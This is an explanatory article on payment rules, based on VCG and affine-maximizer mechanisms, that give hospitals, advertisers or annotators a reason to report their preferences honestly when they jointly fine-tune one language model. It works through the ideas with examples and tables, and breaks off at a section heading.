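# Payment rules for truthful reporting when several parties fine-tune one AI model

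## What would it mean to charge the parties who shape a shared model?

A payment rule for a shared AI model sets charges that give everyone who helps shape the model a reason to state their preferences honestly. The need for one arises in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a developer adjusts a language model that already writes fluently so that its responses suit a particular party. When several parties commission one model together, as five hospitals might, the developer has to combine their preferences, and each hospital can shift the result in its favor by exaggerating its own. Economists have studied the same problem in auctions and public works since the 1960s. Their standard remedy is to charge each participant for the loss its presence causes the others, and computer scientists have recently begun to apply it to language models.

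### How a reward model changes a language model

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and fine-tuning shifts those probabilities. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with people picking the response they prefer from each pair they are shown. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each response y a score r(y), so that the scores predict the picks. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if its score is one point higher, and 88% if its score is two points higher.

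The developer next trains the language model to produce responses that score well, but with a brake. Scores are reliable only for responses that resemble the ones people compared. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, training without a brake drives the model towards degenerate responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. So the developer penalizes distance from the reference model, the model as it stood before this stage. Write π₀(y) for the probability of response y under the reference model and π(y) for its probability under the new one. The training objective is then

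J(π) = E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(y)] is the average score of the new model's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number λ sets how much a given distance costs.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) credits the formula to Peters and Schaal (2007). The formula follows from the rate at which J changes as the probability of response y increases, which is r(y) − λ·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − λ. At the best model this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise the developer could raise J by moving probability from one response to another.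 So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/λ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

Rawat works through a case with only two possible outputs, advice to keep an engine or to replace it. The reference model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the rewards are 1 and −0.5, and λ is 0.5. The factor exp(r/λ) is 7.39 for keeping and 0.37 for replacing. Multiplying by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives 96.8% and 3.2%. If λ were 5, the same rewards would raise the probability of advising to keep the engine only from 60% to about 67%.

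With several parties, the developer replaces the single score with a sum. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, give each party i a reward model rᵢ and a weight wᵢ, the number of people the party represents. They maximize the weighted sum of the parties' average rewards, minus the penalty. They also allow distance measures other than KL, but with KL the formula above still holds, with w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y) in the exponent.

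An example shows how this can cause problems. Suppose two hospitals of equal size want opposite things from a summary of a patient's notes. One gives the technical version a reward of 1 and the plain version 0, and the other does the reverse. The reference model is indifferent between the versions, λ is 1, and each hospital has weight 1. The best model splits 50–50. If the first hospital claims three times its true size, the exponents become 3 and 1, and the model writes the technical version 88% of the time. The first hospital's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and the other's falls to 0.12, so the total reward is unchanged. But the model has moved away from the reference, so the objective, computed with the true sizes, drops from 1 to about 0.67.

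### Who the parties are

Sun and colleagues have in mind departments of one company, or hospitals in one city with different specialities. These groups share core values but differ in emphasis, and training a separate model for each would cost too much. Instead, they commission one model, report their preferences, and split the training bill, possibly unevenly. Charging them is natural here because somebody has to pay for the training anyway, so the only question is how to divide the cost.

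Soumalias and colleagues use advertising as their example. A user asks a chatbot for good ways to learn a musical instrument online, and two advertisers, one selling lessons and the other instruments, each want to be mentioned in the answer. The platform wants the advertisers' money but also wants the user to find the answer helpful. The reference model therefore represents the user's interests, and λ sets the exchange rate between the platform's two goals. The method reweights candidate answers without changing the model's training, but it has the same objective as the fine-tuning proposals.

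The parties can also be annotators, the people who compare the model's responses. An annotator with strong political views may skew their comparisons to pull the model towards those views. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their judgments, so the developer has to choose incentives along with the method of combination. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) likewise treats annotators as possibly strategic and pairs a method of pooling their opinions with a scheme for eliciting honest ones. In this setting, the developer normally pays the annotators instead of charging them. As *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, most research on annotators' incentives assumes contracted professionals, which leaves out the ordinary users whose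 clicks developers might want to learn from.

### What the payments have to achieve

From here on, a party is anyone whose reward model or preferences help shape the shared model, and the provider is whoever trains or runs that model and handles the money. In Sun and colleagues' game, the provider first announces two rules. The training rule takes all the reported reward models and weights, plus the reference model, and returns one fine-tuned model. The payment rule takes the same reports and returns a charge for each party. Setting every charge to zero gives the setup that most earlier work on combining reward models assumes, where nobody asks whether the reports are honest.

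What a party gets out of this is its value for the resulting model minus what it pays:

uᵢ = wᵢ · vᵢ − pᵢ

where vᵢ is the average reward of the model's responses under the party's true reward model. Economists call this form quasi-linear utility. It carries a heavier assumption than it seems to, because it puts rewards and money on one scale. Human comparisons don't supply that scale: they reveal how much better one response is than another in units of how consistently a person chooses, and a careless rater's units differ from a careful one's. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, who compute payments directly from pairwise choices, assume that the planner already knows each person's consistency. Sun and colleagues fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting each party's highest reward to 1. Whether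 a hospital would really trade a point of reward for a fixed sum is a question that neither convention answers.

A mechanism (a training rule and a payment rule together) is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), if honest reporting leaves each party at least as well off as any lie would, whatever the others report. A hospital can therefore safely tell the truth without guessing what the other parties will claim or whether they are lying.

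Individual rationality means that taking part never leaves an honest party below a stated baseline. Sun and colleagues set the baseline at zero, so an honest party's value for the model is always at least as large as its payment. Budget balance means that the payments among the parties sum to zero, so no money is left over or needed from outside.

### Three neighbours and a bench

The classic way to get truthful reports is easiest to see with a decision much simpler than training a model. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) uses a yes-or-no public project that affects everybody once it exists, such as a new bench in a community garden. Suppose that, of three neighbours, Ana would gain 30 euros' worth of pleasure from the bench, Ben would lose 10 because it spoils his view, and Chloe would lose 12. The total is +8, so a community that cares about the sum should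 build it.

A majority vote would wrongly reject the bench, two to one, because it ignores how strongly people feel. With two options and no payments, though, voters can't gain by lying. Adding up reported values takes the strength of people's preferences into account, but it rewards misreporting. If Ben claims he would lose 20 euros instead of 10, the total becomes −2, the group rejects the bench, and he avoids an annoyance he values at 10 euros.

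The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism still adds up the reports, but it also includes a charge. The community works out what the decision would have been without each person's report. Anyone whose report changed the decision is pivotal, and pays an amount equal to the other two people's combined loss from the change.

| Neighbour | True value | Sum of the other two | Decision without them | Payment | Final position |
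|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +30 | −22 | no bench | 22 | +8 |
| Ben | −10 | +18 | bench | 0 | −10 |
| Chloe | −12 | +20 | bench | 0 | −12 |

Ana pays 22 because the bench leaves Ben and Chloe worse off by 22 in total. Ben and Chloe pay nothing, because the bench would be built even if either one were left out. If Ben repeats his lie, he blocks the bench and becomes pivotal. Ana and Chloe would together have gained 18 from it, so he pays 18 to avoid a loss of 10.

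Ana cannot do better by lying either. Her report decides only whether she gets the bench at a price of 22, which Ben's and Chloe's reports set. The bench is worth 30 to her, so she wants it at that price, and she gets it by reporting honestly. If it were worth only 15 to her, an honest report would mean no bench, and inflating her report enough to get it would make her pay 22.

The same logic applies to many decisions besides the bench. Under VCG payments, each person's final position equals the total value of the outcome to everyone, minus a number that depends only on what the others reported. For Ben that number is 18, so he ends up at 8 − 18 = −10 with the bench and 0 − 18 = −18 without it. He can't change the 18, so he does best by helping the community pick the outcome with the highest total value, which he does by reporting honestly.

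Two features of the example matter for shared models. First, Ben and Chloe are honest and still end up below zero, so VCG does not satisfy individual rationality against a baseline of "no bench". It does guarantee that nobody does worse than by keeping silent, since the bench would have been built anyway. Sun and colleagues get their zero baseline because they assume that rewards are never negative, so in their set-up a hospital may gain little from the shared model but cannot be harmed by it. Second, Ana's 22 euros must leave the group. Osborne and Rubinstein show that handing the proceeds back to the participants can give them a reason to lie again.

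William Vickrey described an early form of the idea in 1961, in an auction whose winner pays the second-highest bid. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended it to collective decisions like this one. With a language model, the possible outcomes are all the probability distributions over responses, rather than the two in the bench example. The sum also includes the distance penalty, which belongs to no party. Sun and colleagues handle this term with affine-maximizer payments, a generalization of VCG.

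### Whether anyone charges this way

No developer appears to have reported using such payments to decide how a model is trained. Sun and colleagues describe "a potential economic scenario" and tested their version on Llama-2 7B, a small open model Meta released in 2023, with two groups whose sizes they made up. Landolt and colleagues tested theirs in a numerical study of a local electricity market, without a language model. Some researchers doubt that such payments are practical. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which develops a payment-free alternative, calls financial incentives "often impractical in real-world applications".

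The nearest commercial practice is advertising in ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that OpenAI uses a dedicated language model to interpret what a user may want to buy before an auction. The auction sets the price and picks the winning ad, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, which drew on an OpenAI engineering post of October 21, 2026. The advertiser buys a placement. Benji Shomair, who runs monetization at OpenAI, said in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that the answers "are separate from the ads and not influenced by the ads". If the company's account is accurate, OpenAI has deliberately kept bids from influencing the answers, and that influence is what Soumalias and colleagues would auction.

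Silence from developers is weak evidence, though. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) documents that technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for how a developer chose its annotators and combined their judgments. A vendor could also charge a group of client firms for influence over the model under a private contract, and outsiders would probably not hear of it.

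## Why do parties exaggerate, and how does the affine-maximizer payment stop them?

In the example of the two hospitals, one hospital pulled the model toward its own preferences by claiming to be three times its true size. A provider could prevent that lie by verifying each hospital's size. But it can't verify how much a party dislikes a response, and Sun and colleagues prove that a party can usually gain by misstating this too if parties aren't charged for their reports. The lie in their proof is simple enough to use without knowing anything about the other parties.

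### What each party knows and reports

The model takes one prompt at a time, and each prompt has a large but finite set of possible responses. Each party i keeps its reward model rᵢ and its size wᵢ, a whole number of people, to itself. The provider knows how large a party could be, but not its true size or scores.

If the provider accepted any scores, a party could multiply all of its own by ten and outweigh the others. Sun and colleagues therefore rule out negative scores and fix the scale in one of two ways. Under maximum normalization, each party's favourite response scores 1. Under summation normalization, a party's scores for all responses add up to 1, so every party has the same total to distribute. Their main results hold under both.

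Party i's claimed size wᵢ and scores rᵢ(y) enter the training objective only as the product wᵢrᵢ(y), so doubling either has the same effect. Normalization fixes the scale of the scores, leaving size as the only source of extra weight. This assumes that members of different parties have equal amounts at stake, which also matters for the payments.

The training rule is the welfare-maximizing one, with a general penalty D(π) in place of the KL term. It maximizes

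J(π) = w₁v₁(π) + … + wₙvₙ(π) − D(π)

Sun and colleagues allow any penalty equal to the average of f(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the reference model's responses, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = λu·log u gives the KL penalty, f(u) = λ(u − 1)² gives the χ² penalty, and f(u) = λ|u − 1| gives total variation. They also assume that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses and that training finds the exact maximum of J.

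### Lowering the score of what you like least

In a simple example, parties A and B have one member each, and the model can give two responses, x and y. The reference model gives each response a 50% chance, and training uses a KL penalty with λ = 0.5. Party A scores x at 1 and y at 0.4, while party B scores x at 0.7 and y at 1. The totals are 1.7 for x and 1.4 for y. Dividing the 0.3 gap by λ gives 0.6, so the trained model produces x with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.6) = 0.646. A's average reward is then 0.787 and B's is 0.806.

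Now suppose A claims that y is worth 0 to it. The gap between the totals grows to 0.7, and the model produces x 80.2% of the time. Judged by its true scores, A now gets 0.881 on average, while B's average drops to 0.759. A could do this without knowing B's scores, just by lowering its report for the response it liked less.

With the KL penalty, a party can raise its average reward by lowering its reported score for its least favourite response, z, however many responses there are. Lowering that score by ε multiplies the weight of z in the formula for the best model by exp(−wᵢε/λ) and leaves the other weights unchanged. After normalization, z is less likely and every other response is more likely by the same factor, so the party's average reward must go up.

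Sun and colleagues' proof (of their Theorem 4.2) covers the other penalties as well. At the best model, the quantity

w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y) − f′(π(y)/π₀(y))

has the same value μ for every response y, by the argument that gave the KL formula earlier. Because f is convex, f′ grows with the probability of y. Suppose party i lowers its score for z and the probability of z does not fall. Then the quantity for z is smaller than before, so μ is smaller. At every other response the scores are unchanged, so f′ has to be larger to match the new μ, and the probability has to be higher. All the probabilities together would then exceed one, which is impossible. So z does become less likely, and the same reasoning shows that all the other responses become more likely.

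Under summation normalization, the party must reassign the points it takes from z, and it gives them to its favourite response. The favourite then becomes more likely and z less likely. The remaining responses either all become more likely or all become less likely, and the party gains in both cases.

This argument requires the party to prefer some responses to others, since a party that likes all responses equally gets the same reward from any model. The party's lowest true score must also be above zero, or there is no room to lower it. When both conditions hold, the lie gives the party a higher reward than an honest report would, whatever the other parties report.

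Theorem 4.3 deals with a party whose lowest score is already zero, and here the argument depends on which response the party misreports. Sun and colleagues work out how the party's average reward responds to a small change in its reported score for each response y. They need f to be smooth and strongly curved, which excludes total variation. Their general formula is complicated, but with the KL penalty it reduces to

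t(y) = (rᵢ(y) − vᵢ)/λ

where vᵢ is the party's average reward from the model as it stands. If t(y) is positive, the party gains by overstating its score for y, and if t(y) is negative, it gains by understating it. In other words, a party should talk up anything better than what it currently gets on average and talk down anything worse.

Under maximum normalization, a party that fully follows this advice reports 1 for everything above its average and 0 for everything below. The provider can then no longer tell a response the party loves from one it finds slightly better than average.

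Sun and colleagues show that a party can profit from lying if t(y) is not zero for some response, a condition they call "highly likely to occur". That seems right for the KL penalty. Under maximum normalization, a party has no profitable lie only if every score strictly between 0 and 1 exactly equals the average, or if there are no such scores. The second case is not so unusual. For example, a compliance office that asks only whether a response breaks a rule has true scores of 0 and 1, and it can't gain by changing them.

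The compliance office can still exaggerate its size, a lie that neither theorem covers. With the KL penalty, a party's average reward rises with its claimed size at a rate of Var(rᵢ)/λ, where Var(rᵢ) is the variance of its scores over the current model's responses. This rate is positive unless the party is indifferent between those responses. The two hospitals, like the compliance office, already had scores at 0 and 1, so they could lie only about their size.

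When both A and B exaggerate, the results are as follows. The last column gives the objective J, computed with the true scores.

| A's report (x, y) | B's report (x, y) | Chance of x | A's value | B's value | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest (1, 0.4) | honest (0.7, 1) | 0.646 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 1.572 |
| (1, 0) | honest (0.7, 1) | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.759 | 1.543 |
| honest (1, 0.4) | (0, 1) | 0.310 | 0.586 | 0.907 | 1.456 |
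| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 1.550 |

Each party does better by exaggerating, no matter what the other does, so without payments both should end up in the last row. There the reports cancel out, and the provider's trained model is identical to the one it started with. A cares twice as much about the choice as B does (a gap of 0.6 against 0.3), but the exaggerated reports erase that difference. As a result, B ends up better off than if both had reported honestly, and A ends up worse off.

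The overall loss here is small, about 0.02 on an objective of 1.57, but it can be much larger in other cases. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that a single strategic annotator can make the trained model arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the proof's example, one annotator disagrees strongly with all the others and overstates its preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including that annotator, cares about. The paper also shows that two published methods for combining diverse preferences, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, can be manipulated. We can infer little about typical damage from a worst case, and Landolt and colleagues note that how preference learning performs with strategic participants is an open question.

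Ordinary reward modelling has a similar weakness, even though no one sets out to combine parties. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooling comparisons from people who differ in ways the data don't record works like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many others they beat. Annotators can have reason to misreport under this rule.

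### What the payment charges for

In an introduction to mechanism design for computer scientists, Nisan starts from Arrow's impossibility results about voting and concludes that no general method can handle strategic behaviour. He then turns to the special case where participants can pay money, for which the VCG mechanism is a very general solution.

Plain VCG would leave the penalty D(π) out of the charge, because no party bears that cost. We can instead treat the penalty as a loss to an imaginary extra participant who wants the model to stay close to the reference. Everyone knows this participant's preferences, so it cannot lie about them. The charge for party i should then also include any loss it causes this participant.

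Write J₋ᵢ(π) for the objective with party i's reward left out, so that it contains the other parties' rewards and the full penalty. Write π₋ᵢ for the model the provider would train if it had only the other parties' reports. Sun and colleagues' payment is

pᵢ = J₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − J₋ᵢ(π)

where π is the model the provider actually trains. The first term is the best the others could do without party i. The second is what they get with it. This is an affine-maximizer payment, named after rules that maximize a weighted sum of reported values plus a fixed term for each outcome. Here the fixed term for a model π is −D(π).

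To see that honesty is best, let party i report anything it likes, and call the resulting model π′. Its utility is its true value minus its payment:

uᵢ = wᵢvᵢ(π′) + J₋ᵢ(π′) − J₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = J(π′) − J₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ)

Here, J is computed from party i's true scores and true size and the other parties' reports. As in the garden bench example, party i can't change the last term. If it reports honestly, the provider chooses the model that maximizes this J. No other report can lead to a higher value, so party i can't gain by lying.

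The argument covers lies about scores, size, or both. It also holds if the other parties lie, because J takes their reports as given and party i still does best by using its own report to maximize J. It does not depend on the KL penalty or on normalization.

Truthful reporting also depends on two other conditions. Party i's value must be a separate additive term in the objective, so that the payment and the value combine into J. The provider must also find the true maximum. If training stops at a model that is good but not optimal, a party might do better with a false report. Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG for their advertising auction because computing the exact best model for every user query is infeasible.

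The payment is never negative, because π₋ᵢ is by definition the model with the highest J₋ᵢ, so the actual model π cannot score higher on J₋ᵢ. The provider therefore never has to pay a party for its report.

An honest party also does at least as well as if it had kept silent. Since π maximizes J,

uᵢ = J(π) − J₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) ≥ J(π₋ᵢ) − J₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = wᵢvᵢ(π₋ᵢ)

The right-hand side is the party's value for the model the others would have trained, with nothing to pay. If no scores are negative, this value is at least zero, as individual rationality requires. If scores could be negative, the party would still do at least as well as by staying silent, but it might be worse off than with no model at all. Soumalias and colleagues face this problem because their platform answers the user even when an advertiser stays out, and the answer may hurt that advertiser.

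Because the payment is based on a comparison with silence, a party pays for its influence on the trained model, not for access to it. A party that gives every response the same score, such as a hospital that is happy with whatever the others choose, has no effect on the model, so it pays nothing and still gets to use it. Sun and colleagues also prove that for the KL penalty, and for other penalties under which similar reports lead to similar models, any other truthful payment differs from this one only by an amount that the party's own report cannot affect.

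### The price of moving the model

With the KL penalty, the payment has a much simpler form. It comes from a general fact about fine-tuning objectives. Let S(y) be any set of total scores, and let π_S be the best model for them, so that π_S(y) = π₀(y)·exp(S(y)/λ)/Z. Taking logarithms and averaging over the responses of any other model π gives

KL(π ‖ π_S) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[S]/λ + log Z

and rearranging gives

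E_π[S] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π_S)

The left side is the training objective for the model π. The right side is the highest objective that any model can reach, minus λ times the distance between π and the model that reaches it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes this identity, with λ set to 1, as the Gibbs variational principle. The identity appears in several forms in physics and statistics, and according to *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017), it is also called the Donsker–Varadhan formula in the theory of rare events.

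Now let S be the other parties' total score. The objective is then J₋ᵢ and the best model is π₋ᵢ, so J₋ᵢ(π) falls short of its maximum by λ·KL(π ‖ π₋ᵢ). That shortfall is the payment:

pᵢ = λ·KL(π ‖ π₋ᵢ)

Each party pays λ per unit of distance between the final model and the model the others would have trained without it.

Party i's utility is therefore wᵢvᵢ(π) − λ·KL(π ‖ π₋ᵢ). This has the same form as the objective in ordinary fine-tuning, with party i as the only customer and the others' model in place of the reference. The best model for party i is then π₋ᵢ(y)·exp(wᵢrᵢ(y)/λ), rescaled to add up to one. An honest report produces precisely this model, because the provider adds party i's scores to the others' in the exponent. So the formula gives a second proof of truthfulness, and applying the identity once more gives the honest party's utility:

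uᵢ = λ·log E₋ᵢ[exp(wᵢrᵢ(y)/λ)]

where E₋ᵢ is the average over the responses of π₋ᵢ. Soumalias and colleagues arrive at the same expression by another route, for an auction that chooses from a finite list of candidate answers. They start from a different payment formula that leaves a constant open, and they set the constant so that an advertiser with zero reward for every candidate ends up with exactly zero.

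By the same identity, if a party's false report leads to the model π′ instead of the model π that an honest report would produce, the party loses exactly λ·KL(π′ ‖ π) in utility.

For a party whose scores vary little compared with λ, there is a handy approximation. Let m be the mean of wᵢrᵢ(y) over the responses of π₋ᵢ, and let σ² be its variance. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order gives

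uᵢ ≈ m + σ²/(2λ)

The party's value for the final model is about m + σ²/λ, since reweighting responses by exp(wᵢrᵢ/λ) raises their average score by roughly σ²/λ. The payment is the difference between value and utility:

pᵢ ≈ σ²/(2λ)

Taking part raises the party's value by about σ²/λ, where σ² is the variance of its scores under the others' model, and the party pays about half of that gain. Adding a constant to all its scores changes nothing. The variance, and so the payment, is largest when the others' model splits its probability between responses that the party scores very differently. If the others' model would almost never produce the responses that the party objects to, the party pays little for its objections. The variance grows with the square of the party's size, so a party twice as large pays about four times as much, or twice as much per member.

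The approximation σ²/(2λ) fails for strong preferences because it keeps growing while the real payment levels off. Even a party so large that the final model always gives its favourite response pays only λ·log(1/q), where q is the probability that the others' model would give that response.

### What A and B pay

In the example, if A had not taken part, the provider would have trained on B's scores alone. The chance of x would have been 0.354, and B's average reward would have been 0.894. With A present, the chance of x is 0.646 and B's average reward is 0.806. The penalty is the same in both cases because 0.354 and 0.646 are equally far from the reference value of one half, so A pays only for B's loss, 0.087. A's utility is 0.787 − 0.087 = 0.700, which the logarithmic formula also gives.

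If A reports 0 for response y, its value rises to 0.881 as before, but its payment rises to 0.211. About 0.13 of the payment is B's loss, and the remaining 0.08 covers the extra distance from the reference model. A's utility falls to 0.671.

The payment must cover the penalty as well as B's loss to keep A from lying. If the provider charged A only for B's loss, as plain VCG would, A would still end up with 0.700 by reporting honestly, but it would get 0.747 with the lie.

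The table lists some of A's other options, assuming B reports honestly. The values use A's true scores and its true size of one.

| A's report | Chance of x | A's value | A's payment | A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest (1, 0.4) | 0.646 | 0.787 | 0.087 | 0.700 |
| exaggerated (1, 0) | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.211 | 0.671 |
| honest scores, claims two members | 0.858 | 0.915 | 0.272 | 0.643 |
| understated (1, 0.7) | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.022 | 0.678 |
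| indifferent (1, 1) | 0.354 | 0.613 | 0 | 0.613 |

As A exaggerates more, its value keeps rising, but its payment rises faster. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments with Llama-2 7B. Understating doesn't help either, because A saves 0.065 on the payment but loses 0.087 in value.

For B, the penalty works in the other direction and lowers the payment. Without B, the provider would have trained on A's scores alone, the chance of x would have been 0.769, and A's average reward would have been 0.861. B's presence lowers A's average reward by about 0.074, but it also pulls the model back towards the reference, which reduces the penalty by about 0.055. B therefore pays only the difference, 0.019. The variance approximation gives 0.082 for A and 0.016 for B, both a little low. The provider collects 0.107 in total and, as with Ana's 22 euros, can't simply return it to the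 people who paid it.

Honesty remains A's best choice even if B lies. If B reports (0, 1), A's utility is 0.522 if it reports honestly and 0.483 if it also exaggerates. B's lie also lowers its own utility, from 0.787 to 0.671 when A is honest.

The incentive to be exactly honest is weak, however. If A reports 0.35 for y instead of 0.4, it loses only about 0.0006 in utility. Small lies lose little in general, because the lost utility is λ times the KL divergence between two models, which shrinks with the square of the difference between them when that difference is small. A party with even a slight outside reason to shade its report, such as wanting to look tough to its own members, could therefore do so and lose almost nothing. An honest party that slightly misjudges its own scores also loses almost nothing.

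The payments also don't enforce the assumption that every member has the same stake. Suppose A's one member cares twice as much as B's does, so that the true scores are 2 and 0.8. Maximum normalization turns these into 1 and 0.4, so A's honest report is the same as before. Measured with its true scores, A's utility from reporting honestly is 2 × 0.787 − 0.087 = 1.487. If A claims to have two members, its utility is 2 × 0.915 − 0.272 = 1.558, so it gains by lying about its size despite the payment.

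This is arguably the right outcome, since the resulting model maximizes the total once A's real stake counts in full. But size then means how much a party is willing to pay for, no longer how many people it represents, so a provider that wants to weigh the parties by headcount would have to check the headcounts itself.

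## Which ways of combining preferences can payments make truthful?

The affine-maximizer payment relies on a training rule that adds up the parties' values. A provider might prefer a rule that doesn't add them up, such as one that protects whichever party gains least from the shared model. Economists call a training rule implementable if some payment rule makes it truthful, and in 1987 Jean-Charles Rochet found the exact condition for implementability.

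### Rochet's condition

If the other parties' reports are fixed, each report the remaining party could make leads to one model at one price, so the provider is in effect offering a price list. The party reports honestly if doing so gets it the model on that list that it values most after subtracting the price.

Some training rules admit no such price list. Suppose the model can give three responses, x, y and z, and the rule always gives the party its second choice:

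| True scores (x, y, z) | Response the rule gives |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 1 | x |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | y |
| 0, 1, 0.6 | z |

A party with the scores in the top row gets x but prefers z by 0.4, so z must cost at least 0.4 more than x. Likewise, the middle row requires x to cost at least 0.4 more than y, and the bottom row requires y to cost at least 0.4 more than z. Together, these would require z to cost at least 1.2 more than itself. This contradiction arises only when all three rows are possible. If only the top two are possible, for example, any price for x that is 0.4 to 0.6 above the price of y works.

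To state the condition in general, call a party's scores and size together its type. Let V_t(π) be the value of model π to a party of type t, and let π_t be the model the provider trains when the party reports t. A party of type t that reports honestly instead of claiming to be type s gains

ℓ(s→t) = V_t(π_t) − V_t(π_s)

before payments. Honesty is best only if the extra charge p_t − p_s is no larger than this gain. Adding these inequalities along any loop of types makes the payments cancel, which leaves

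ℓ(t₀→t₁) + ℓ(t₁→t₂) + … + ℓ(t_k→t₀) ≥ 0

This is cyclic monotonicity. In the second-choice example each gain is −0.4 and the sum is −1.2.

Rochet proved that the condition is also sufficient, and Sun and colleagues give a proof that constructs the payments. They fix a starting type and set the payment for type t to the smallest total of gains over all chains of types from the starting type to t. Cyclic monotonicity guarantees that repeating a loop can't keep lowering this total. The smallest total for t is at most the smallest total for s plus the gain on the step from s to t, so p_t ≤ p_s + ℓ(s→t), which is what truthfulness requires.

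A welfare-maximizing rule passes the test. It picks π_t to maximize V_t(π) + J₋ᵢ(π), where J₋ᵢ is the rest of the objective, so ℓ(s→t) is at least J₋ᵢ(π_s) − J₋ᵢ(π_t). These differences sum to zero around a loop, so the sum of the gains can't be negative.

A party's value for a model is its average score, which is linear in the model's probabilities. When values are linear, a rule is implementable if and only if its outcomes are the slopes of some convex function of the party's type (Rochet, 2024, *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*). With the KL penalty, that function is the honest party's utility, λ·log E₋ᵢ[exp(wᵢrᵢ(y)/λ)], and its slope with respect to wᵢrᵢ(y) is the probability of y in the trained model. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) rebuilds the theory of truthful mechanisms on this basis.

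When a party can vary each score freely, payments can make a smooth rule truthful only if raising the party's score for y changes the probability of z by exactly as much as raising its score for z changes the probability of y. With the KL penalty, both effects equal −π(y)π(z)/λ.

### Why max-min fails

The max-min rule picks the option that leaves the worst-off party as well off as possible. Suppose party 2 values options a and b at 0.6 and 0.7, and party 1's values are one of the following:

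| Party 1's values (a, b) | Lower of the two values under a | Lower of the two values under b | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | a |
| 1.0, 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.65 | b |

Party 1's preference for a over b has grown from 0.1 to 0.35, yet the rule has switched from a to b. If party 1 values a at 0.3 and b at 0.2, it reports honestly only if a costs at most 0.1 more than b. If it values them at 1.0 and 0.65, a has to cost at least 0.35 more than b, because otherwise party 1 would claim the lower values to get a. No pair of prices meets both requirements.

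Letting the model mix the two options doesn't help. Suppose the reference model gives each option a 50% chance, and the provider maximizes the lower of the two parties' average rewards minus a KL penalty with λ = 0.1. The model then produces option a 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. The probability of a moves in the wrong direction at every λ. In the first case party 1 is always worse off, so the rule favors a, which party 1 prefers. In the second case party 2 is worse off unless a is rare, so the rule favors b, which party 2 prefers.

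Payments cannot make Nash social welfare, the product of the parties' rewards, truthful either. If party 2's values stay at 0.6 for a and 0.7 for b, while party 1's values rise from 0.15 for a and 0.10 for b to 1.0 and 0.9, the products for a and b go from 0.09 and 0.07 to 0.60 and 0.63. The winner changes from a to b, even though party 1's preference for a over b has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10.

Sun and colleagues note only that their payment doesn't apply to Nash welfare or to MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, because neither objective is a sum of the parties' values. In an appendix, they give cyclic monotonicity as the test for all other training rules, but call it complex to check and leave finding a simpler condition to future work.

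Max-min and Nash welfare fail because a party facing a price list cares only about the differences between its values for the models, while these rules also respond to the level of those values. If all of a party's values rose by 0.5, it would choose the same model from the price list as before. But under these rules, when party 1's values rise, it stops being the worst off and loses its influence on the choice, and no payment can get it to report such a rise truthfully.

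Normalization weakens this objection. Once every party's favourite response scores 1, a party's level is its distance from its favourite, which is a difference. Suppose party 1 prefers response x to response y by a gap of g₁, while party 2 prefers y to x by g₂. Without a penalty, max-min gives x with probability g₁/(g₁ + g₂). This probability rises with g₁, so suitable payments exist if the parties' sizes are public. If both gaps are 0.5, party 1 would pay about 0.10.

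The rule fails again if party sizes are private. A party of one member with a gap of 0.5 has 0.5 at stake, and a party of three members with a gap of 0.2 each has 0.6 at stake. If party 2's gap is 0.5, a max-min rule that compares rewards per member gives x half the time in the first case and 29% of the time in the second. The party with more at stake gets x less often, so no payment can make the rule truthful.

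The failure can also return when there are more responses, even with public sizes. For example, options a and b could be joined by one response that only party 1 likes and one that only party 2 likes, each scoring 1 with the party that likes it and 0 with the other. If the reference model produces these responses so rarely that the penalty keeps them out of the trained model, the choice is still between a and b. The original example then still applies, with every party's top score equal to 1.

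### How far Roberts' theorem reaches

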